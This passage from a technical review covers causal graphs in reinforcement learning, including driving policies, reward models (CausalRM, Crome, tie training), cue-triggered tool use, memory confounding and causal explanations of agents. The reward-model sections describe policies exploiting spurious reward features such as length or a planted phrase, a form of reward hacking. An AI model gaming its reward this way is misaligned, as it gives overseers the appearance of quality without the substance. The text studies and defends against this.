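| Straight on | 11.35% | 14.45% | 14.20% |
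| Right turn | 7.00% | 10.25% | 9.20% |

The new method also earned the highest average reward on all three manoeuvres, with 5.96, 6.12 and 7.42 compared with 5.36, 5.64 and 6.98 for the best baselines. Its average speed was within 0.15 metres per second of the closest baseline's, so it didn't avoid collisions simply by driving slowly.

It is much less clear that the separation found causes. Wang, Jin and colleagues treat intervening on Z_s as equivalent to conditioning on it, which is valid only under assumptions about the causal graph that they don't test. The objective can also give the wrong split a better score. Suppose half the roads are bright and crowded, the other half are dark and empty, and the car should slow down only in traffic. The right split puts traffic density in Z_c and brightness in Z_s. The first term is then 0, because brightness alone reveals the action. The second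 term is 1, because the two parts share one bit of information. Putting both variables in Z_c and leaving Z_s empty lowers the terms to −1 and 0. Leaving aside the last two terms, training would therefore lead to the second split and keep brightness as a "causal" feature.

The new graph can't show the direction of influence either, because its formula gives the edge from car A to car B the same strength as the edge from B to A. The test traffic came from the same simulated junction as the training traffic, so the lower collision rates may be due to a more compact input rather than the removal of a spurious correlation.

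### GTL-CIRL: learning rules about causes on a graph

Another approach is to represent causes as explicit rules. *Inferring Causal Graph Temporal Logic Formulas to Expedite Reinforcement Learning* (Partovi Aria and Xu, 2026) presents GTL-CIRL, which learns a policy and such rules together. GTL-CIRL uses ordinary Q-learning and no graph neural network. The paper was presented in a bridge program at AAAI 2026 rather than in the main track.

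The rules have the form "do(cause) leads to effect", where each side can refer to a node, its neighbours and a time window. Robustness is the margin by which a sequence of events satisfies or violates a condition. For example, if the voltage at a node must stay at 0.90 or above and the readings are 0.93, 0.88 and 0.95, the robustness is −0.02, because the lowest reading is 0.02 below the limit. If the voltage only has to reach 0.90 at some point, the robustness is +0.05, because the highest reading is 0.05 above it.

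Training is a loop:

1. The agent acts and earns a reward based on robustness.
2. When the effect fails to occur, the method stores the episode as a counterexample. It also changes each state variable slightly and simulates what follows, to find more cases where the cause is present but the effect is not.
3. It simulates episodes in which it enforces or prevents the proposed cause. From these it scores whether the cause is sufficient for the effect and whether it is necessary. A third score measures how common the cause is.
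4. An optimizer uses the scores to adjust the rule's thresholds and time windows.

In the first study, the agent edits genes in a simulated network of cells. The correct rule applies to a cell with a certain pattern of mutations and at least one neighbour in a supportive state. The agent has to modify gene 1 within steps 0–3, gene 2 within steps 3–6 and gene 4 within steps 6–9, and the disease then disappears between steps 12 and 15. The second study uses a standard 14-node model of a power grid. Under its rule, if a node's voltage and all its neighbours' voltages are below 0.90, generation should rise within one to five steps.

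In both studies, GTL-CIRL learned faster than plain Q-learning and a method that estimates rewards for untried actions. The paper shows this only as success-rate curves, without final numbers. Plain Q-learning received only the environment's own reward, so some of the advantage may come from GTL-CIRL's more informative reward rather than from its causal rules.

Simulated interventions provide better evidence of causation for these rules than recorded returns do for fitted weights. But the method starts from a template for each rule and a graph of connections, and neither study tests it on a spurious correlation that holds in training but not in testing. The power rule is also closer to an operating instruction than a discovered cause, because the agent controls generation.

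### What to check before calling a graph network causal

Whether an edge in the graph represents a cause depends partly on where the edge came from. An edge that represents a power line marks a physical route for influence, but two cars joined by an edge because they are within 30 metres of each other may have no effect on each other. Edges learned from data depend on the assumptions of the learning method. *CARGO*, for example, scores one vehicle's influence on another by comparing predictions for different actions. It states that the scores are causal only if the second vehicle's observations and the estimated context account for everything that links the first vehicle's action to the second's response, and if the data cover enough different actions.

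Researchers can then test the edges by intervening on a node. In *Causal Agents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) asked people to label which road users affected a self-driving car in recorded scenes. On average, only 13% of the road users did. Deleting the others should not change a forecast of the car's path, but it changed the tested models' forecast error by 25–38% on average. None of these models was a graph neural network, but the same test would work on one.

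However, deleting road users can give misleading results. If two pedestrians block the road, removing either one changes nothing, while removing both lets the car drive on. In *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer*, Rahimi, Luan and colleagues (2023) point out that human labels also miss indirect effects, such as one pedestrian making another step into someone's path. They therefore reran simulated scenes with one agent removed at a time and measured how far the path of interest moved. The forecasting models they tested were partly resilient to the removal of irrelevant agents but struggled with indirect effects. Graph networks in particular need to handle these effects, since a main reason for using them is to carry one agent's influence to another through a third.

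Removing an agent is a drastic change, so a tester may prefer to alter its action. *MAGIC* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces one agent's action and compares what happens to its teammates over several steps. It uses the result to reward helpful influence during training, but the same comparison could check an edge in the graph.

Finally, comparing the model with one that uses a fully connected graph shows whether the choice of edges matters, provided the rest of the network stays the same. Zhao and colleagues found that message passing beat a single network over all the nodes on most tasks, but this tests the architecture, not the edges. *Causal Process Models* includes another useful control, which replaces the learned choice of edges with a random one.

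Prediction error is a poor measure for this comparison. In *Learning Local Causal World Models with State Space Models and Attention* (2025), removing the sparsity penalty raised a model's error only from 0.00029 to 0.00035, but raised the average number of wrong edges from 1.4 to 16.4. The comparison also requires testing in a shifted environment. In the Unlock task, for example, GRADER's fully connected variant received almost as much reward as GRADER itself until the correlation broke.

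## Spurious correlations in reward models and language-model agents

A language model is also a policy, whose state is the text so far and whose action is the text it adds. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), its reward comes from another network, the reward model. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, the reward model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write responses that score well.

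The reward model assigns a score r(x, y) to response y for prompt x. In the standard Bradley–Terry model, the probability that people prefer y₁ to y₂ is σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). A response that scores one point higher than another therefore has a 73% chance of being preferred. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, whether the scores come to depend on content or on style. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.53 between an ordinary reward model's scores and response length.

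### Why length earns a reward

In a simulation from *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a hidden variable U, the user's engagement, affects both a response's content C and its length L. Content alone determines quality, so the graph is L ← U → C → quality. The reward model receives the exact length but only a noisy measure of the content.

This noise is enough to give length a weight. For an invented example, let C and L each equal U plus independent noise, let the measured content M equal C plus more noise, and give U and every noise term a variance of 1. The best linear prediction of C is then

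0.6·M + 0.2·L.

If the reward model had C as an input, its weight on length would be zero. Length helps predict the quality of existing responses because a long response suggests an engaged user and therefore good content. But during reinforcement learning, the policy sets the length itself. This is an intervention that cuts the arrow from U to L, so adding ten units of padding raises the reward by 2 without improving quality.

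More data of the same kind doesn't solve this. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, studied direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Suppose there is one content feature and one style feature. Let μ_c and μ_s be the average differences between winner and loser, scale both features so that the mean squared difference is 1, and let ρ be the average product of the two differences. Their solution for unlimited data, which assumes small score differences, then gives style the weight

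θ_s = (2/β) · (μ_s − ρμ_c) / (1 − ρ²),

where β controls how closely the policy stays to its starting point. The weight is zero only if μ_s = ρμ_c. With μ_c = 0.5 and ρ = 0.4, winners would have to exceed losers in style by exactly 0.2. A larger difference teaches the policy to add style, and a smaller one teaches it to avoid style.

### CausalRM: splitting a response's representation

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, try to keep such features away from the reward. Their graph has two groups of factors in each response: causal ones, which determine the true reward, and non-causal ones, such as length or flattery. Their method, CausalRM, works as follows:

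1. A language model reads the prompt and response and produces a vector h.
2. An encoder turns h into two smaller vectors, z_c with 128 numbers for the causal factors and z_n with 512 for the rest.
3. A reward head computes the score from z_c alone and learns from human preferences in the usual way.
4. An adversary tries to predict the preferred response from z_n. The encoder receives the adversary's training signal with its sign reversed, so it learns to make z_n useless for this purpose.
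5. A decoder rebuilds h from both vectors, which discourages the encoder from simply discarding information.
6. A penalty on each vector limits how much information it can carry.

The table shows results for mathematics. Reward accuracy is the percentage of pairs in which the reward model scored the preferred response higher. Policy accuracy is the percentage of problems that a language model solved after PPO training with that reward model. "New" problems come from data sets outside the training distribution. GoalRM trains its representation to distinguish good responses from bad ones, and InfoRM limits the information in a single vector.

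| Reward model | Reward accuracy, familiar | Reward accuracy, new | Policy accuracy, familiar | Policy accuracy, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 67.9 | 83.0 | 67.8 | 83.1 |
| GoalRM | 68.3 | 82.2 | 72.5 | 88.5 |
| InfoRM | 66.1 | 82.5 | 48.0 | 49.9 |
| CausalRM | 70.1 | 85.6 | 74.0 | 89.6 |

The policy scored more than 6 points higher than the one trained on the standard reward model. GoalRM, which doesn't separate causal from non-causal factors, achieved most of that gain. InfoRM's policy collapsed because it often stopped giving a final answer in the required format.

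In open-ended dialogue, CausalRM raised reward accuracy from 70.6% to 72.3% on familiar data and from 59.7% to 62.3% on new data. A language-model judge rated CausalRM's policy better than the standard one in 55% of familiar cases and worse in 12%, with ties in the rest. Two other judges also favoured CausalRM.

#### Does the split separate causes from shortcuts?

The training objective gives little reason to expect z_c to exclude shortcuts such as response length. Suppose the longer response usually wins in the training data. The adversary could use length if z_n contained it, so the encoder learns to remove it from z_n. The decoder still needs length to rebuild h, so the encoder stores it in z_c, where the reward head can use it. The limit on z_c penalizes all information equally, so training still favors keeping a shortcut that predicts preferences well.

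Yang and colleagues prove that the causal factors can be recovered up to an invertible transformation, but the proof assumes that the data come from several environments in which the spurious factors vary, and that z_c has the same distribution in all of them. No term in the objective enforces the second assumption.

The behavioural tests are more encouraging. In one, the researchers put the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" before 80% of preferred responses and 20% of rejected ones in the training data. A rule based only on the phrase would have picked the preferred response about 80% of the time. They then tested the models with the phrase added equally often to preferred and rejected responses. On familiar data, the standard model's accuracy was 11.4 points lower than after clean training, and CausalRM's was 1.7 points lower.

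A second test changed only the final answer in mathematical solutions. When the change made a correct answer wrong, CausalRM lowered the solution's score in 86% of cases, compared with 65% for the standard model. CausalRM was therefore more sensitive to a real cause of quality, as well as less sensitive to a planted shortcut.

It is unclear how much of this comes from the causal split, because the split needs the two information penalties to work. Without them, CausalRM scored 46.0% on the familiar data in the phrase test, below the standard model's 59.2%, even though it still had the split and the adversary. The adversary also helps, since removing only the adversary lowered the full method's score from 70.6% to 67.3%.

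### Crome: editing the causes of quality

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, start from much the same graph but change the training data instead of the representation. Their method, Crome, prompts a large language model to list the attributes that make an answer good, such as accuracy and relevance. The same model then rewrites answers to improve or worsen one attribute at a time, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version.

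Such edits can change style too, since a clearer answer may also be longer. Crome therefore adds pairs of answers to an unrelated question and labels them as ties, which doesn't require anyone to name the spurious features. For example, two bread recipes are equally useless as answers to a question about tax, even if one is better formatted. The loss for a tie is smallest when both answers get the same score.

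On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, Crome reached 87.8% accuracy when the 9-billion-parameter model Gemma-2 compared pairs directly. In the same setup, the ordinary model reached 81.2% and RRM, an earlier method that also adds training pairs, reached 82.5%. On a benchmark that rewrites inputs without changing their meaning, Crome did better than the baselines on 21 of 23 types of change. But on RewardBench's harder chat questions, it did worse than RRM in three of the six comparisons across base models and types of reward model.

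Some of Crome's gain may come from knowledge in Gemini 2.0 Flash, the larger model that named the attributes and wrote the edits. With the weaker Gemma-3-27B in that role, accuracy was 85.2%, still higher than RRM's.

To test how the reward model affects responses, Srivastava and colleagues had a language model write several candidates and used the reward model to select one. When there were 32 candidates, GPT-4 preferred the response selected by Crome in 45% of cases and the one selected by the ordinary reward model in 22%. This test is easier than the PPO training in the CausalRM experiments, because the language model is fixed and can't learn to produce new kinds of responses that exploit the reward.

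### Tool use triggered by a cue

A spurious correlation can also enter through the prompt, even when the reward correctly checks the final answer. *Spurious Tool Use* trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions with two tools, web search and a Python interpreter. The training set had 500 factual questions, which benefit from search, and 500 mathematics questions, which benefit from code. In each run, the researchers attached one cue to every factual question. The cue was a label imitating a web index, a tag reading "reference", or an instruction to put the final answer between answer tags. None of these cues affects which tool a question needs.

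They then asked the same mathematics questions with and without the cue. DeepMath contains the harder problems, and GSM8K contains school problems that were not used in training.

| Cue | Search rate on DeepMath, with and without cue | Search rate on GSM8K, with and without cue |
|---|---|---|
| Answer tags | 23.4% and 1.7% | 9.5% and 0.0% |
| Web-index label | 22.6% and 2.7% | 40.1% and 0.9% |
| Reference tag | 9.5% and 1.8% | 21.3% and 1.2% |

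The largest increase was 39.2 points. For agents trained without any cue, adding one at test time raised the search rate by at most 1.8 points. The problem would have been easy to miss by measuring only accuracy, because an agent can search, ignore the results and still answer correctly. On DeepMath, the agent searched far more often with the web-index label, but its accuracy was 53.4% with the label and 54.0% without it.

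The reverse experiment attached code-like cues to the mathematics questions. These cues raised Python use on factual questions by at most 5.2 points, about as much as in agents trained without a cue. According to the paper, this is because a shortcut forms only once the agent has learned to use the tool well. During training, validation accuracy rose from about 45% to 75% on factual questions but stayed between 45% and 50% on mathematics.

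The agent's competence can't be the whole explanation. When the researchers attached code-like cues to the factual questions, which the agent did learn to answer, the search rate on mathematics rose by at most 3.5 points. The cue also has to suggest the tool. Both conclusions are tentative because they come from one model, with one 30-step training run per condition, and the two kinds of question differ in more than how well the agent learned them.

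The paper also defines a worst-group measure, R_max, which is the highest average error in any group when the examples are divided by task and by whether the cue is present. The gap R_max − R_avg is supposed to show reliance on the cue, but the paper reports no values for either quantity. If error means a wrong final answer, the measure would also miss every needless search that left the answer correct.

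As a remedy, the researchers had a small language model, GPT-5 Nano, judge whether each tool call was necessary. A correct answer earned 1 point and each unnecessary call subtracted 0.5. Search on mathematics questions fell to 0.3% or less with every cue, and accuracy stayed about the same or improved. The results for this remedy cover only mathematics, so they don't show whether the agent still searched when a factual question required it.

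### Spurious correlations stored in memory

Some agents save records of earlier steps and retrieve them later, so a misleading association can affect many decisions. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) studies this with three graph patterns:

- **Explicit confounding.** A recorded variable affects both what the agent retrieves and which action is right. In a household task, the category "heat and place" brings up memories that mention a microwave and also makes going to the microwave correct. The agent may learn to go there whenever a memory mentions one.
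- **Unmeasured confounding.** The common cause, such as a user's unstated preference, is missing from the record.
- **Collider bias.** Whether the agent stores an entry depends on several things, including a true cause of the outcome. Among stored entries, unrelated content then correlates with that cause.

The benchmark draws on household tasks, science experiments, long conversations and online shopping. For each recorded sequence, a program builds a graph of queries, memory states, reasoning and responses, using time order and recorded actions to set the arrows. It then finds pairs of variables that correlate but have no directed path between them, and sorts them into the three patterns. A correlated pair without a recorded connection counts as unmeasured confounding, so this category could include real effects whose arrows the program failed to draw.

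The researchers tested four memory systems with three language models. The table gives averages over the four data sets for two systems that store memories as graphs. The last three columns give the percentage of cases in which the agent's reasoning followed the spurious pattern. CAMEL is the paper's remedy.

| Language model and memory | Accuracy on original tasks | Explicit confounding | Unmeasured confounding | Collider bias |
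|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6, no memory | 37 | 11 | 13 | 14 |
| Qwen3.6, G-Memory | 74 | 51 | 64 | 60 |
| Qwen3.6, AriGraph | 78 | 56 | 69 | 65 |
| Llama 4, G-Memory | 68 | 47 | 55 | 44 |
| Llama 4, G-Memory with CAMEL | 77 | 28 | 35 | 26 |
| Llama 4, AriGraph | 64 | 54 | 66 | 51 |
| Llama 4, AriGraph with CAMEL | 74 | 35 | 47 | 31 |

Memory roughly doubled Qwen's accuracy on the original tasks but made it four to five times as likely to follow a spurious pattern. Some of that increase is unavoidable, because an agent without memory can't retrieve a misleading entry. Unmeasured confounding had the highest average in each of these systems, though it wasn't highest on every data set. A single spurious retrieval also affected accuracy several steps later.

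CAMEL changes how the agent writes and retrieves memories, without retraining the language model:

1. When the agent stores an entry, CAMEL subtracts the average vector of the entries written in the same step. If two entries have vectors (5, 1) and (5, 3), subtracting their average leaves (0, −1) and (0, 1). The shared 5, which represents their common context, disappears.
2. It decides whether to store an entry by how much the entry differs from existing ones, regardless of whether the action succeeded. This is meant to prevent collider bias.
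3. At retrieval, it finds directions in which entries vary more between steps than within them. It takes the usual top candidates and ranks those with small components in these directions first.

CAMEL reduced all three kinds of error and improved accuracy on the original tasks. However, it treats whatever the entries of a step have in common as spurious. Shared context can be a real cause. For example, standing at an open fridge affects what a household agent should do next. The higher accuracy suggests that losing such context did little harm on these tasks.

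### What the graph adds to simpler fixes

No algorithm learned the graphs' arrows from data in any of these studies. Researchers drew them for CausalRM and Crome. In the tool-use experiment, the researchers knew the cue was irrelevant because they had added it. In the memory benchmark, a program set the arrows by fixed rules, and CAMEL doesn't use that graph. The graphs are mainly useful for defining what counts as an error and suggesting how to test for it.

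Simpler fixes usually target one named feature, such as response length. One common penalty subtracts 0.001 times the response's length from its reward. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) balances how often longer and shorter responses win in the training sample, and gives the reward model a separate term for length. Results have been mixed. In *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025), a length penalty and a version of DPO with a length term shortened responses only to a limited extent.

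A length penalty can also worsen bias. In the CausalRM experiments, the ordinary reward models already gave lower scores to longer mathematical solutions, and a penalty would have lowered those scores further. *One Bias After Another* (2026) cautions that length bias isn't just a spurious correlation, because a longer response may contain more useful information, and that existing corrections often go too far. It aims only to prevent extra length from changing the reward when the correctness of the answer stays the same.

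Yang and colleagues compared CausalRM with two methods in which the developer specifies the feature to ignore. ODIN has separate outputs for quality and length. The other, from *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025), penalizes differences in the reward model's behaviour between groups of responses, such as short and long ones. When the specified feature was length, reward accuracy on new mathematics problems was 83.2% for ODIN, 83.6% for the group penalty and 85.6% for CausalRM, compared with 83.0% for the standard model. CausalRM's average score also varied least with length. The comparison didn't include length-balanced data or a plain length penalty, so it doesn't show whether those would do as well.

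Balancing the training data did work in the tool-use experiment. The answer-tag cue increased searches on DeepMath by 21.7 points when every training question with the cue was factual, by 11.7 points when 80% were, and by zero when 70% were. Balancing requires knowing the cue, but it needed no causal model or judge. The result comes from a single cue.

Adding ties is another way to change the data, and in principle it can weaken shortcuts that nobody has named. Moya and colleagues add pairs of equally good responses that differ in style and label either one as the winner with equal probability. This adds a positive number t to the denominator of the formula for θ_s, which becomes 1 + t − ρ². With ρ = 0.4 and t = 1, the weight on style falls by 54%. A feature loses weight only if it differs between the two responses in the tied pairs.

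A tie doesn't change the policy if the policy already gives both responses the same score. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) therefore choose the ties with the largest score differences, and achieve similar reductions with fewer ties than random selection requires. However, they create the candidate ties by applying a known change to the spurious feature, so this version of the method requires someone to identify that feature first.

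Without that knowledge, someone must judge which responses are equally good. A discussion of *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a post about the original method, considers ties chosen by careful evaluators. These ties reduce the weight on features that impress only hasty readers, but they can't correct errors that careful evaluators also make.

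## Explaining a policy with a causal graph, and whether it helps people

Researchers also use causal graphs to explain what an agent does, and they often call methods that produce such graphs interpretable. This can mean any of three things:

- The graph correctly describes the environment. The car's graph, for example, has an arrow from traffic density to the reward and none from brightness.
- The graph correctly describes which variables the policy uses to choose its actions.
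- The graph helps a person predict what the agent will do, or find and correct its mistakes.

Each claim needs different evidence. Accurate predictions of the next state support only the claim about the environment. Learning what a policy uses requires changing the policy's inputs and checking whether its actions change, as in the intervention test or ReCCoVER. Only an experiment with people can show whether a graph helps them.

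A policy can ignore the causal relationships in a correct graph of its environment. The graph of the car's training roads is the same whether the car slows down for traffic or for daylight. If a developer shows this graph next to a car that slows down for daylight, people may conclude that the car is responding to traffic. The papers on GRADER and RSC-SAC say their learned graphs improve interpretability, but they don't test this on people.

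### Answering "why" and "why not" questions

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) presents a procedure for answering questions about an agent's actions using an action influence model, a structural causal model whose arrows are labelled with actions. The main example is StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build armies and destroy each other's bases. The numbers of barracks and supply depots affect the number of soldiers only when the agent trains soldiers, so the arrows for those effects are labelled "train soldiers".

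To answer "Why action A?", the procedure finds the variable that A directly changes and follows the arrows from there to the reward. It reports that variable, the variables just before the reward, and the reward. It leaves out the rest of the chain to keep the answer short.

To answer "Why not action B?", the method simulates the conditions under which B would have been the better choice. It then compares the chain for B under those conditions with the chain for A in the real state, and reports only the values that differ. For example, suppose someone asks why the agent built a supply depot and not barracks. The agent has one depot, while the simulated conditions include three. The answer is therefore that the agent built the depot to increase its number of depots, with the eventual goal of destroying more enemy units and buildings.

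A simplified version for the car compares the two actions directly. Suppose the car is travelling at 15 metres per second, 20 metres behind a vehicle travelling at 10. The reward is one point per metre, minus 100 for a collision. The car slows to 10 metres per second, and a passenger asks why it didn't hold its speed. Over the next five seconds, the model predicts:

- **Slowing down:** the gap stays at 20 metres and the car covers 50 metres, for a reward of 50.
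- **Holding speed:** the gap shrinks by 5 metres per second, so the car hits the vehicle after four seconds and 60 metres, for a reward of 60 − 100 = −40.

The answer is that holding its speed would have caused a collision. But this calculation didn't use the policy, so the passenger would have received the same answer if the car had slowed down because of the daylight. If the car had instead held its speed because the road was dark, the procedure could have traced a path from speed to distance to reward and produced the explanation that the car held its speed to cover more ground.

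The simulation also does not specify how chance events are treated. Deng and colleagues distinguish a prediction about an intervention from a counterfactual, which is a claim about what would have happened on this occasion with the background variables unchanged. Suppose the vehicle ahead happened to speed up to 15 metres per second after two seconds, and would have done so whatever the car did. If the car had held its speed, the gap would have shrunk to 10 metres and stayed there. Slowing down was still sensible given the information available to the car, but the statement that holding its speed would have caused a collision is false for that occasion.

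### Connecting the explanation to the policy

*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, a 2020 paper that builds on action influence models, acknowledges that these models describe the environment and not the policy, so it trains a small decision tree to imitate the policy. It then explains an action with the variables that the tree uses to choose the action and that are also in the causal chain from the action to the reward. In one StarCraft II example, someone asks why the agent built a supply depot. The explanation from the tree alone is that the agent has four army units and one barracks. The combined explanation includes the army units and the goal of destroying more enemy units and buildings, but not the barracks.

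This filter makes explanations shorter, but it can hide a spurious correlation. If the car's tree used both brightness and traffic density, the filter would remove brightness because it isn't on the path to the reward. People would then see only the sensible part of the policy's behavior. A developer looking for spurious correlations should examine the unfiltered tree.

Fidelity is how closely an explanation matches what the policy does. Both papers measured it by using their explanation models to predict the agent's next action. The table gives the accuracy of these predictions in percent, using the best of three equation types for the action influence model.

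| Environment | Action influence model | Small decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 86.0 | 96.8 |
| MountainCar | 69.7 | 88.7 |
| Taxi | 74.2 | 82.4 |
| LunarLander | 72.1 | 72.8 |
| BipedalWalker | 56.9 | 68.0 |
| StarCraft II | 94.7 | 97.4 |

The tree has an advantage because it learns directly from the agent's actions. The action influence model must infer the action from the variable furthest from its predicted value, which assumes that the agent acts nearly optimally.

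An explanation can be perfectly accurate in this test and still use the wrong variable. On the car's training roads, a tree that uses only traffic density predicts every action of a car that follows the brightness rule. Its predictions are wrong only on a dark, crowded road or a bright, empty one. A useful fidelity test therefore has to include states where the suspected correlation does not hold.

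### Explanations from a causal world model

Action influence models need a person to draw the graph. Yu, Ruan and Xing (2023), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model*, learn it from data with conditional independence tests. They point out that earlier causal world models, including GRADER, mainly aimed to improve generalization. Their method builds an explanation in four steps:

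1. Train a network to predict each next-step variable from its parents in the graph. The network gives each parent a weight that depends on the action, since a variable may matter under one action and not under another.
2. Starting with the action in question, predict the next few steps and let the policy choose the later actions.
3. Draw the arrows whose weights exceed a threshold. At the first step, leave out any next-step variable that the action can't affect.
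4. Highlight every path that leads to a reward the user cares about.

One test used a small StarCraft II task in which the agent earned a point for each soldier it produced. The researchers reduced hundreds of game variables to six, including the amount of money and the numbers of workers and barracks. The resulting explanation for building a supply depot was sensible: the agent needs a depot before it can build barracks, and the number of depots limits the number of soldiers.

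However, the graph had no arrow from workers to money, even though more workers bring in more money. Yu and colleagues conclude that the agent had not tried building workers often enough for this effect to show in the data. The missing arrow misrepresents the game, but it also gives a developer a clue about a strategy the agent has neglected.

To measure accuracy, the researchers designed an environment with spurious correlations and a known graph. Their method correctly recovered 99.3% of the dependencies under each action, compared with 97.0% when learning a separate graph for every action and 90.0% when using the network's weights without first removing arrows. In the StarCraft II task, using weights without causal discovery also led to false explanations, such as that the number of supply depots grows naturally with time.

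These results concern the environment. Yu and colleagues argue that explanations are more faithful to the agent's intentions if the agent trains on the same model. But the policy is a separate network, and training on a correct model doesn't prevent it from relying on a spurious input, such as the light in the lever-and-door task. The later actions in an explanation come from the real policy, so the explanation can show what the agent would do next. But its arrows show how those actions affect the world, not which inputs led the policy to choose them.

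According to the paper, a graph with fewer arrows is easier to read but gives the model less information for its predictions. In four control and game tasks, agents trained with the sparse model performed about as well as those trained with dense ones. The experiments did not test whether the explanations helped people.

### ExplainableSCM

ExplainableSCM, from da Costa Cunha and colleagues, is less causal than its name suggests. It trains a network f to predict the next state from the action and all the current state variables, with no graph to restrict the inputs. The importance of variable i is the average size of the change in the prediction when that variable changes slightly:

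Iᵢ = E[ |∂f(s, a)/∂sᵢ| ]

The network predicted the next state almost perfectly, with an average correlation of 0.997 across CartPole and LunarLander. It ranked the pole's angle as most important in CartPole and the horizontal position as most important in LunarLander, which fits the physics of both tasks.

The paper describes the explanations as 82% more stable, meaning that their importance scores varied less across similar states than randomly generated scores did (96% less in CartPole and 68% less in LunarLander). Random scores are a very weak comparison because they vary by design. Stability also doesn't show that the scores are correct, since a method that gave the same wrong scores in every state would be perfectly stable.

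The formula also measures what affects the next state, not the agent's choice. The policy influences the scores only through the states it visits. In the CartPole experiment where ordinary PPO relied on eight misleading inputs, these scores could not have revealed that reliance. To detect it, a tester would have to measure how the policy's action probabilities change with each input.

### The StarCraft II user study

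Madumal and colleagues tested their explanations on 120 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They divided participants equally among four groups:

- The first saw only video of the agent playing.
- The second also received explanations from an older method, which name a relevant variable that an action is likely to increase.
- The third received explanations from the action influence model.
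- The fourth received a more detailed version of these, which included the agent's basic actions.

After learning to recognize the agent's actions, participants watched five 15-second clips. Those in the explanation groups could ask as many "why" and "why not" questions as they liked. The action influence groups received both a written answer and the relevant part of the graph, so the study doesn't separate the effect of the graph from that of the text.

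**Task prediction.** Participants then watched eight new clips and predicted the agent's next action in each. Four involved behavior that the earlier explanations had covered, and four required combining what participants had learned from different clips. A correct answer earned 2 points, "I don't know" earned 1 and a wrong answer earned 0, for a maximum of 16.

| Explanation | Average score |
|---|---|
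| Video only | 8.53 |
| Relevant variable | 8.97 |
| Action influence model | 10.90 |
| Detailed action influence model | 10.20 |

People scored significantly higher with the action influence model than with video alone (p = 0.006) or the older explanations (p = 0.034). Scores with the detailed version did not differ significantly from either of these, or from scores with the simpler version. An average of 10.90 is far from perfect, since someone who always answered "I don't know" would have scored 8. The action influence model kept its advantage over both comparison groups when the researchers gave no points for "I don't know".

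**Satisfaction.** Participants rated the explanations from 1 to 5. The action influence model scored significantly higher than the older explanations for completeness (by 0.87 points), sufficient detail (1.01) and satisfaction (0.74). Participants also predicted the agent better, but their ratings of how well they understood it were only 0.40 points higher, which was not significant (p = 0.316).

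**Trust.** The groups did not differ significantly in their confidence in the agent, or in how predictable, reliable and safe they considered it. Madumal and colleagues suggest that people may need more interaction with the agent, or that it wasn't a trustworthy player. If it wasn't, a good explanation should not have raised trust.

This is evidence that a causal explanation can improve people's predictions, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers drew the graph by hand, it had only nine state variables, and the agent could take only four actions. The agent didn't rely on a planted shortcut, so the study didn't test whether the explanations would reveal one.

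### A second study with weaker results

*Distal Explanations* repeated the comparison with 90 people in three StarCraft II scenarios: an adversarial match like the one in the first study, and two new scenarios. Each participant saw all three, each with a different type of explanation. The new type, a distal explanation, also mentions a later action that the current one makes possible. For example, the agent trains soldiers so that it will have enough of them to attack. The idea came from an earlier experiment in which people wrote 240 explanations, often mentioning a future action.

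The table gives the share of correct answers. In the first two scenarios, participants predicted the agent's next action. In the collaborative scenario, they chose their own action to help the agent. The paper gives two different figures for the action influence model in the adversarial scenario.

| Scenario | No explanation | Action influence model | Distal explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 38% | 50% or 53% | 60% |
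| Rescue | 62% | 71% | 80% |
| Collaborative | 46% | 50% | 81% |

The action influence model was significantly better than no explanation only in the adversarial scenario (p = 0.019), and only in a test that treated all answers as independent. Each person gave four answers per scenario, which are probably related. A second test found no significant difference in any scenario, with p = 0.056 in the adversarial one. The results are all in the same direction as those of the first study, but they are too uncertain to confirm them.

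Distal explanations were significantly better than no explanation in all three scenarios, but significantly better than the action influence model only in the collaborative one. Participants in that scenario also rated them higher on all four measures of quality. Knowing what the agent plans to do next is especially useful to someone who has to help it. But distal explanations also use a decision tree and a network that predicts later actions, so the study doesn't show that the causal graph caused the improvement.

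### CausalXRL

In *CausalXRL*, Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) aim to explain games in which each player controls many units at once. They use MicroRTS, a simplified strategy game on a 16-by-16 grid. The raw state has 27 features for each square, or 6,912 numbers, which is too many to read as a graph. Experts therefore chose a short list of readable features, each a count such as the number of blue barracks or red workers. Blue is the agent's team and red is its opponent.

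CausalXRL then tests every ordered pair of features:

1. Record games played by the trained agent and calculate how each count changes from one record to the next.
2. Predict the change in one count from the values of the others with Bayesian additive regression trees, a method that adds up the predictions of many small decision trees and estimates its own uncertainty.
3. Compare the prediction when the supposed cause is one standard deviation above its average with the prediction when it is at its average. Hold the other inputs fixed.
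4. Draw an arrow if the 95% range of estimated effects lies entirely above or below zero.

Applying this to all the recorded games gives a global graph of the agent's overall strategy. A local graph uses the same trees for a single moment and adds a number to each arrow showing the size and direction of the effect. In one example, a local graph shows that more blue barracks lead to more blue ranged units, which lead to fewer red heavy units. Shortly afterwards, a newly built ranged unit destroyed a red heavy unit.

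#### What the arrows represent

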